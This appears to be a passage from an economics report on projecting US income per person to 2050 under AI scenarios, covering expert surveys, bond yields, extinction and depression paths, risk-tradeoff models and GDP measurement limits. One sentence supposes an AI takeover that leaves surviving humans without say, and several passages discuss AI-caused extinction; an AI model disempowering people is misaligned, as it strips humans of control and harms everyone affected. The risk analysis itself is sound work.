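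In their numbers, capital starts with a yearly return of 50 percent under full automation, and people stop adding to it when the return reaches 14 percent, the sum of impatience and wear. If m is the fixed input's share of income, output can rise by at most

(0.50 ÷ 0.14)^((1 − m) ÷ m)

| Fixed input's share of income | Maximum rise in output |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 95,000 times |
| 20% | 163 times |
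| 30% | 20 times |

At 10 percent, the share in Korinek and Suh's example, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly affect a chart ending in 2050. At 30 percent, the ramp from 2027 would be close to its limit by 2050, and growth would have slowed long before then. The formula also assumes that capital can always partly replace scarce land or minerals. If production needs a minimum amount of some material for each unit of output, the ceiling is lower, and better technology can raise it only by reducing that minimum.

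## Giving the paths probabilities, including collapse

The paths all start from $85,000 in 2024 and end between about $103,000 and $4.7 million in 2050. Without probabilities, readers have to guess which paths to take seriously. Expert surveys and bond prices offer some guidance on the paths near the trend, but much less on the extremes.

### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which covered 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours to complete. It ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to a summary of the same title by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the survey.

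Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs and run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
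- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent.

Respondents then forecast total US GDP growth, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2045–2049 and converts it to growth per person by subtracting the 0.1 percent population growth that the CBO projects for those years. The income columns start from $85,000 in 2024 and assume that the growth rate changes in a straight line from each group's forecast for 2025–2029 to its forecast for 2045–2049.

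| | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid AI | Per person, overall | Per person, rapid AI | Income in 2050, overall | Income in 2050, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.4% | $154,000 | $193,000 |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 5.2% | $164,000 | $256,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9% | $154,000 | $216,000 |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | $158,000 | $225,000 |

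The overall forecasts are close to historical trends for total GDP, as Karger and colleagues say, but not for GDP per person. Because population growth is slowing almost to zero, the same GDP growth now means faster growth in income per person. The economists' 2.4 percent is above the 150-year trend and almost a percentage point above the 1.5 percent in the CBO-based path. Some respondents may have assumed faster population growth. But the economists also expected labour productivity to grow by 2.5 percent a year by 2050 while a shrinking share of adults worked, which is roughly consistent with their GDP forecast.

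In the rapid scenario, where machines outdo people at most tasks, the median economist expects GDP growth to rise by only one percentage point, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. This result lies between Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast simulations, much closer to the slow one. No group's median is close to 30 percent. In their written explanations, economists most often cited the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and limits on energy and chips.

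These medians deserve only moderate trust. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the study's "well-known" group, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that displaying historical data prominently in the survey may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

### What the forecasters disagree about

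Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after dividing the variance of the economists' GDP forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of spread | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
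| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

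The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are close together: 2.0 percent with slow AI, 2.6 percent with moderate AI and 3.3 percent with rapid AI. Disagreement about which scenario is likely therefore makes little difference to expected growth. It would matter a great deal if everyone agreed that rapid AI meant 18 percent growth.

The result for 2050 is also less clear than it looks, because the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method counts that as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues mention that each scenario also combines software with robots, so people who chose the same one may have imagined different machines. They think this had a limited effect, since most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in software than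 in robots.

### What has changed since the survey

AI has improved quickly since February 2026. The best models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly the standard the slow scenario set for 2030. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The economists' 39 percent probability of slow progress now looks too high for cognitive work, though neither achievement is evidence about robots.

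Expecting faster AI progress would not by itself change the economists' growth forecasts much. If they raised the probability of the rapid scenario from 14 to 50 percent and kept their other views, their average growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

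Some individual forecasters have moved further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, expects a slower path. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected human-level AI to take another three decades.

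A forecast of income needs both a date for full automation and a growth rate after it. Suppose Erdil's median is right and income per person grows by 2 percent a year until 2040. If growth then jumps to 18 percent, income reaches about $610,000 in 2050. If it rises only to the 3.4 percent that economists expect with rapid AI, income reaches about $163,000.

### What interest rates imply

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders therefore have to offer savers a higher rate in both cases. In the simplest version,

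r = ρ + η × g + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth of consumption per person, η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a rising path, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Earlier studies found only a weak link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues think this is because those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Using inflation-linked bonds, and long-run inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they found that real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in an essay, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets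 were badly wrong.

Real rates have since risen, and the 10-year US real yield was 2.92 percent on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). With the same values of ρ and η, that yield implies expected growth of 1.9 percent a year, close to the historical trend. The match is a coincidence, since setting η to 2 lowers the implied growth to about 1 percent. But no reasonable value of η makes a 2.92 percent yield consistent with a confident expectation of explosive growth by 2036.

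A small probability is much harder to rule out. Suppose there is a chance p that, before a bond matures in h years, its holder is either dead or so rich that the payment is worthless. The bond's price then falls by the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) ÷ h

A 50 percent chance of collapse would add 6.9 percentage points to a 10-year yield. A 10 percent chance would add only 1.1 points to a 10-year yield and 0.35 points to a 30-year yield. Yields also change by these smaller amounts for many other reasons.

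It is hard to tell what caused the rise in yields during 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the increase in 10-year yields since February has been in real rates, as the theory would predict if investors had become more convinced about AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields did fall during an earlier sell-off in October, when frightened investors bought government bonds. Federal Reserve policymakers also disagree about how AI affects interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

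Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the theory more directly by looking at US bond yields around the release dates of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI raises expected growth. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

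The simple theory, taken literally, implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Both seem odd responses to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI makes government debt safer and that its gains go to wealthy people who save most of their income. The statistical evidence is fairly strong for a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not for 30 days once they correct for testing many bonds at once. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

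A model by the economist Caleb Maresca shows how faster growth could lower interest rates. In it, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains are uneven, so people who expect to lose from AI have good reason to save more. Chow and colleagues had already noted that greater uncertainty about future consumption can lower rates. Another objection is that economic growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) puts it. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, for example, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they become, and they would keep saving.

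Bond yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth or extinction within ten years, but we can't infer from them whether the probability is 1 percent or 10 percent.

### Recessions and depressions

Most of the plausible bad outcomes lie between steady growth and extinction.

The mildest collapse would be a bust in AI investment. The roughly $650 billion that large technology firms committed to AI infrastructure in 2026 is about 2 percent of US GDP, so a complete halt would directly reduce GDP by no more than that. Falling share prices and unpaid loans could do more harm. As a rough guide, US income per person fell by about 4 percent between 2007 and 2009. If a similar recession replaced two years of 2 percent growth and the economy never caught up, income per person in 2050 would be about $131,000 instead of $142,000. Investors can overpay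 for a technology that works, so a bust could happen even if AI kept improving.

A disaster on the scale of the Depression would be far worse. A war, a financial collapse or a large AI-assisted cyberattack might cause one. If income per person again fell by 29 percent before 2050, and 2 percent growth then resumed from the lower level, income in 2050 would be about $93,000. If the economy caught up completely, as the United States roughly did after the 1930s, income would be back at $142,000. The tests of the long-run trend could not settle which outcome to expect.

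One Depression in 154 years implies about a 1 in 6 chance of another by 2050, but a single event is very weak evidence for any probability.

### Drawing extinction

GDP per capita is undefined when nobody is alive, so the line at zero on the Dallas chart is only a convention. It is slightly misleading because it looks like a fall into extreme poverty, whereas people might be richer than ever on the day before an extinction.

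GDP per capita is also a poor measure of catastrophes short of extinction. Income per person could rise after a plague that killed half the population but left every machine intact, or after a takeover in which AI systems ran a huge economy and the surviving humans had no say in it. A chart can show extinction more clearly by ending the line at a marked date, with the probability of extinction written beside it.

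Richey dismisses both singularity lines as "stories with axes" and takes only the trend line seriously. The criticism is fair for the lines as Wynne and Derr drew them, since neither has a stated growth rate, mechanism or probability. But there are models of explosive growth, and anyone can check their assumptions. Extinction has no comparable model of income and doesn't need one, because the only things to estimate are its probability and timing.

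Leaving out the extreme lines can also mislead readers, who may take a missing path for an impossible one. Many AI researchers think extinction is possible. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That number comes only from those who chose to reply, and nobody can check it against past extinctions. It is still a reason to show the path, if the chart gives a probability and its source.

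### How much risk higher income is worth

Extinction and explosive growth could both come from the same technology, so a society may have to decide how much of one risk to accept for the other. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, studies this with a deliberately simple model. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. People accept the gamble if it increases their expected lifetime well-being, so the highest risk they would take is

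1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with AI, if they survive)

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 only a quarter as much.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
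| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 33% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 3, and AI also halves death rates | 25% |

Jones would not take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, so he concludes that a risk aversion of 1 does not describe his own preferences. At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable would much rather stay alive than own more things. He was surprised by the last row, where AI also cures diseases and doubles life expectancy. People then accept a much larger risk, because they are weighing one way of dying against another.

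The model assumes that everyone is identical and that society chooses once. In reality, a few companies make most of the decisions, while everybody bears the risk. The model also counts only people alive today, and giving weight to future generations would make extinction a much greater loss.

Jones uses similar reasoning to ask how much to spend on safety. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding how safe to make a road. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. During the pandemic, by Jones's figures, the US gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Jones thinks that $100 billion a year for AI safety would be easy to justify, compared with current spending of perhaps $1 billion, though the right amount depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.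 *The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and that society spends far too little on safety even when risk aversion is 1.

### A mixture of four paths

A chart-maker can combine the paths once each has a probability. The weights below are only an example. The 15 percent for rapid AI is close to the economists' 14 percent, but no survey or model supports the 5 percent at either extreme.

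| Path | Weight | Income in 2050 | Contribution to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction, counted as zero | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| 2 percent trend | 75% | $142,200 | $106,700 |
| Rapid AI, as economists see it | 15% | $193,000 | $29,000 |
| Explosive: twenty-year ramp from 2027 to 18 percent | 5% | $1,219,000 | $60,900 |
| Mean | | | $196,600 |

The mean, or expected value, is about $197,000. The median, which has half the probability on each side, is the trend path's $142,000. Income has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding the mean, so presenting $197,000 as the income to expect would be misleading.

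The explosive path contributes almost a third of the mean, and small changes to it move the mean a long way. If the ramp starts in 2037 instead of 2027, the mean drops to $151,000. If growth jumps to 18 percent at once in 2027, the mean is $370,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the trend to the original explosive path adds about $10,800. None of these changes affects the median. (In a fuller calculation each path would be a band and not a single number, and the median would move a little.)

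The mean is also a poor measure when extinction is possible. Excluding the explosive-growth and extinction paths and rescaling the other weights gives a mean of $151,000. Giving each of those two paths a 5 percent chance raises the mean to $197,000, so anyone who judged the future by mean income would welcome the gamble. People in Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would refuse it. It is better to report the probability of extinction separately and average only over the paths with survivors, which here gives a mean of $207,000 and leaves the median unchanged.

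The median is useful for a household or business that wants one realistic number to plan around. The mean is better for questions about totals, such as expected tax revenue, but only when an extra dollar matters as much in a rich future as in a poor one.

For most public policy, an extra dollar matters less when incomes are already high, so the average should give less weight to very high incomes. With a risk aversion of 1, the three surviving paths are together worth as much as a guaranteed income of $167,000. With a risk aversion of 2, they are worth $156,000, only about 10 percent above the trend.

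A finance ministry deciding how much it can safely borrow needs the low end of the range, including a depression, which this mixture leaves out. For decisions about AI safety, the most important number is the probability of extinction, which can't be read from any average of incomes.

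## What GDP per capita misses when technology changes

All the paths so far are in real GDP per person, which can be a poor guide to living standards when technology changes quickly. Official statistics may miss much of the benefit of new products, and they leave out most things that people don't buy or sell. Average income can also rise sharply while most people's incomes hardly change.

### How a chained index treats a product that keeps getting cheaper

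Real GDP combines millions of products, so statisticians have to decide how much each one's growth should count. In a chained index, the weights are current shares of spending:

growth of real GDP ≈ sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

The US accounts use a slightly more exact version. Statisticians calculate growth once at last year's prices and once at this year's, multiply the two growth factors, and take the square root.

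Suppose people spend $10 a year on computing and $90 on everything else. The price of computing then halves every year, and other prices don't change. If demand responds weakly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), people buy 41 percent more computing relative to everything else after each halving. If it responds strongly (an elasticity of 1.5), they buy 2.8 times as much.

With the weak response, people in the second year buy computing that would have cost $14.57 at first-year prices, and $92.72 of everything else. Output measured at first-year prices grows by 7.3 percent. The first year's purchases would cost $95 at second-year prices, so output measured at those prices grows by a factor of 100 ÷ 95 = 1.053, or 5.3 percent. The chained figure is √(1.073 × 1.053) = 1.063, or 6.3 percent.

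| | Weak response | Strong response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing's share of spending after ten years | 0.3% | 78% |
| Chained growth in the first year | 6.3% | 9.3% |
| Chained growth in the tenth year | 0.3% | 66% |
| Output after ten years, chained (start = 1) | 1.23 | 17 |
| Output after ten years, at the original prices | 4.5 | 799 |

With the weak response, people end up with 35 times as much computing, yet chained growth has almost stopped. This is reasonable because more computing is worth little to people who already have plenty. Similarly, speeding up one task does little for production when the others stay slow. The fixed-base index in the last row still values computing at its original price, so its growth rate rises to 30 percent a year in the weak case, even though people spend almost nothing on computing. Using the final year's prices throughout would give total growth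 of only 11 percent over the decade.

Explosive growth in AI output therefore makes GDP grow explosively only if people and firms keep spending a substantial share of their money on that output. A model that measures output at fixed prices can show explosive growth that official accounts would never record.

### Computers since the 1970s

The computer is a real example of the weak case. Computing power has risen 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, or about 45 percent a year for fifty years. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would have predicted that the economy would just keep growing at 2 percent.

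Even if computing had been only 0.1 percent of spending in the 1970s, its 100-million-fold growth would have made total output 100,000 times larger at 1970s prices. Chained GDP per person, however, has risen by a factor of about 2.4 since 1973. Information technology's growth has had a small weight in that measure because its share of value added has stayed between 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985, according to slides by Jones.

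Measured growth also depends on how statisticians count improvements in computers. They use hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates how its price would have changed if those characteristics had stayed the same. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) gives the example of the consumer price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although buyers did not pay three quarters less for a machine. That fall, about 10 percent a year, would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth if computers made up 3.5 percent of spending. Counting raw computing power instead would add about 1.3 points. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, since most people value a computer for what it helps them do and would not notice many of the extra transistors.

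Choosing which characteristics to adjust for is harder with AI. If a chatbot subscription stays at the same monthly price while the model behind it gets much better, an index without a quality adjustment shows no price change. Suppose AI services were 0.5 percent of consumer spending and their true price halved every year. Missing that decline would understate annual growth by nearly 0.4 percentage points. The error would be smaller for AI that businesses buy, because GDP counts their final products and would still reflect improvements in the price or quality of those products.

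### The price of light

New products cause a larger problem. A product that did not exist last year has no earlier price, so statisticians usually start tracking its price after it goes on sale. They miss the gain from its arrival, such as the gain from penicillin, which no one could buy at any price in 1900.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, measured such gains for lighting. Conventional price indexes compare candles with candles and bulbs with bulbs, so they miss the savings when people switch from one to the other. Nordhaus instead estimated the price of light itself. A whale-oil candle gave about 0.1 lumens per watt, the electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992 gave 68, according to figures from the study in Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*. Econlib's *William D. Nordhaus* reports that by 1992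 the price of light, after inflation, was less than a tenth of one percent of its 1800 level.

Conventional indexes overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 over those two centuries. This is an error of 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year, almost twice the growth rate of US GDP per capita.

But light is a small part of spending. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for 300 years. With that weight, the error lowers measured GDP growth by only about 0.03 points a year. (The same page calculates that modern lighting has made people 90 percent richer than they would be with Babylonian lamps. Its own numbers, a price fall of 12 in logs and a share of 0.72 percent, give 9 percent.)

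The 2 percent trend would seriously understate growth only if many products were measured as badly as light. Such products would need to make up about 14 percent of spending to hide half a percentage point of growth a year. Medicine, transport and communications have all changed enough to make this plausible, but the lighting study can't establish it. Other errors overstate growth. When women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, GDP rose by the full value of their new output, with no deduction for the cooking and childcare they no longer did.

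Measurement error distorts the comparison between AI-era growth and the historical trend only if the size of the error changes. If official figures understated annual growth by half a percentage point in the age of electricity and do the same now, the comparison still works. But if AI's benefits are harder to measure than those of refrigerators and antibiotics, measured growth could stay at 2 percent while living standards rose faster.

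### What lies outside GDP

Many of AI's benefits may never have a price. GDP includes the data centres that run a free chatbot, but not what its users gain from it. If someone uses AI to do a tax return instead of hiring an accountant, GDP falls, even though they save money and the return is just as good. Korinek and colleagues give no value to AI's use in household production, which they note is largely outside GDP, so their scenarios may understate AI's benefits even if their GDP figures are right.

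Economists can estimate some of this by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion to its US users in 2024. That is about $285 per American, or 0.3 percent of GDP per capita. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, and since 2024 more people have started using AI and the models have become much better. This value would also add to growth only in years when it rose.

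Firms also produce output that GDP doesn't count. When a company spends a year reorganising its work around new software, accountants mostly record the effort as a cost, although it is an investment. Measured productivity dips at first, then rises faster than true productivity once the investment starts to raise output. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that including such investments would have made US TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by 2017. That difference is more than twice the ten-year gain from AI that Aghion and Bunel estimate. Syverson (2026) is more cautious about AI alone, saying that its novelty and measurement problems make it impossible to be certain whether it has affected the whole economy yet.

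Health could be the largest omission. GDP counts spending on medical care but not the extra years of life, so a cheap pill that replaces an expensive operation can lower GDP. Just under 1 percent of Americans die each year. If AI-designed medicines cut that risk by a tenth, the benefit would be worth about $9,000 per person per year, based on the $10 million value US agencies place on a life. That is more than twice what the small boost on the Dallas chart adds to income in 2050. The true value could be much lower, because most people die in old age, when preventing a death adds fewer years of life.

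GDP can overstate welfare when the environment is damaged. Rebuilding after a flood adds to GDP, but GDP doesn't subtract the value of the destroyed houses or of a lost forest that wasn't for sale. In Ye and colleagues' high case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's gains when policy is weak, but GDP would reflect only the part of those costs that reduces production.

### Average income and typical income

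GDP per capita is a mean, so it contains no information about who receives the money. The simplest check is the labour share, which gives

pay per person = GDP per person × labour share

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, but the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total pay is therefore about 1 percent lower than it would have been without AI (1.32 × 45 ÷ 60 = 0.99). Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent above it.

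The US labour share is already at a record low. Workers in nonfarm business received 66.2 percent of the sector's income in late 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026, as Phillips reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 52.8 percent for the second quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Pay has therefore grown about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than output since 1960, although measuring from 1960, when the share peaked, makes the decline look as steep as possible.

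Across the whole economy, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, the article reports. Gross domestic income adds up wages, profits and other incomes, and in principle it equals GDP. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) treats the two as the same. In the same quarter, real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent and company profits rose by $206 billion, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

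These percentages measure different things. The nonfarm business figure includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own work, which employee pay leaves out. Gross domestic income includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. If firms buy more chips that last only a few years, workers' share of gross income can fall even if their share of income after replacement costs does not.

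AI is probably not the main cause of the decline in workers' share of US income so far. The share had been falling for decades, and Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, says that recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). But an AI boom would start from an unusually low labour share.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* that owning capital can make up for lower wages, but most Americans own too little to benefit much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even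 more concentrated. If AI's gains go mainly to these owners, GDP per capita will rise much faster than the typical household's income unless governments redistribute some of the gains.

Some of the income may also leave the country. GDP counts everything produced within a country's borders, whoever owns it. Before taxes and transfers, and ignoring income that residents earn abroad, the paper's equation for residents' income is

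residents' income = wages + (1 − foreign share of capital) × capital income + (1 − foreign share of AI) × AI income

Suppose AI raises a country's GDP from 100 to 130, all the extra income goes to the AI's owners, and foreigners own 60 percent of the AI. GDP rises by 30 percent, but residents' income rises by only 12 percent. This gap is a serious problem for countries that depend on American AI companies. For the United States, profits from abroad could make national income rise faster than GDP.

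### "Per capita" when machines produce and buy

GDP per capita can still be meaningful when machines do most of the production, since the output still belongs to someone. It is harder to interpret when machines also do most of the buying. GDP usually excludes computing time that one AI company buys from another, because the price of a final product already includes its value. But new data centres and robots count as investment, so GDP per person could rise rapidly even if machines were mainly building more machines.

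Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth path requires the economy to invest 56 percent of its output. That leaves 44 percent for people and governments to consume, compared with about 80 percent in the United States today, so consumption would be about 45 percent lower for the same GDP per person. The investment may allow more consumption later, but only if the machines' owners eventually spend the proceeds.

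It makes more sense to subtract income that never reaches people from GDP than to count AI agents as part of the population. Adding a billion agents to 345 million Americans would cut GDP per capita by 74 percent without changing anyone's life. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* subtracts the income that autonomous AI keeps for itself, treating it like income that goes to foreign owners, because neither reaches the country's residents.

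This approach assumes that only human welfare matters. Ruan (2026) makes the same assumption in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* but would revise it given credible evidence that AI systems are sentient. Ruan also warns that output could rise while people's health, independence and social trust decline, and proposes judging progress by people's capacity to flourish. The proposal gives reasons to distrust GDP as a measure of progress, but it deliberately has no formula, so it can't be used to plot an alternative.

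### What to print beside an income chart

A few additional series would cover most of these problems.

| Companion measure | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Median household income, after taxes and benefits | Whether the typical household shares in the growth |
| Labour share | How far pay is falling behind output |
| Consumption per person, including public services | How much output people use instead of reinvesting |
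| Gross national income per person | Income after payments to and from foreign owners |
| Life expectancy | Health gains that GDP leaves out |

Median income is the most useful addition to GDP per person for showing how people will live, but few growth models produce it. Pay per person is a practical substitute because it can be calculated from GDP and the labour share. In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay per person would be about $55,000 with or without AI, while GDP per person would be $122,000 with AI and $92,000 without it. Consumption matters more if growth is explosive, because investment could absorb much of the output. If the boost from AI is modest, a note on how the price index treats AI may matter more, because measurement error could be as large as the boost.

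Measures of GDP, leisure and unpaid work are easier to interpret separately than in one combined index, because the index depends heavily on the values assigned to unpriced things. Nordhaus and James Tobin built such an index in 1972, the Measure of Economic Welfare, which adjusted GDP for leisure and unpaid work, among other things. According to Ormerod, these adjustments suggest that people are better off than GDP implies. But a higher level does not mean faster growth. If leisure and unpaid work were worth as much as GDP and did not grow, adding them would double measured income and cut its growth rate from 2 percent to 1 percent.

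## Checking a path against new data

Explosive growth would show up in GDP figures within a few years, but a modest boost from AI could begin and end without being distinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose that yearly growth has a standard deviation of s points around its mean and that each year is independent of the last. The average over n years then has a standard error of s/√n. Statisticians usually start to take a change seriously at two standard errors, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. A rise of d points reaches that level when

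n = (2s ÷ d)²

If the standard deviation of annual growth is 2 percentage points, a one-point rise in the growth rate takes 16 years to detect. A jump from 2 to 15 percent would be detectable in the first year, because 15 percent is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean.

The standard deviation of annual growth in US income per person has been about 2.2 percentage points since 1950 and about 1.7 since 1985. It is nearly 5 if the data include the Depression and the Second World War. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between one year's growth and the next.

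| Rise in yearly growth | Years needed, s = 2 | Years needed, s = 2.2 | Years needed, s = 2.2, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points | 178 | 215 | 400 |
| 0.5 points | 64 | 77 | 144 |
| 1 point | 16 | 19 | 36 |
| 1.5 points | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 points | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

A run of good years is weaker evidence if good years tend to follow one another. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past, measures this tendency. An autocorrelation of c makes the wait roughly (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as long. For US growth since 1950, c is below 0.1, so it adds at most four years to the 19-year wait. Slow drifts in the underlying growth rate, like the slowdown after 1973, are a bigger problem, and a single correlation doesn't capture them.

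The formula also understates the wait because it treats the old growth rate as known, when it is only an estimate. With 74 years of earlier data, allowing for this uncertainty lengthens the wait from 19 years to 26 for a one-point rise. Even after 26 years, the observed rise has only a 50 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. If growth without AI would have slowed from 2 to 1.5 percent, a one-point gain from AI shows up as a rise of only half a point, which takes 77 years to detect.

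GDP data can't confirm the Dallas chart's boost of 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, because detecting it would take 215 years of data and the boost lasts only ten. Hatzius and colleagues' boost of 1.5 points, also for ten years, would become detectable only shortly before it ended.

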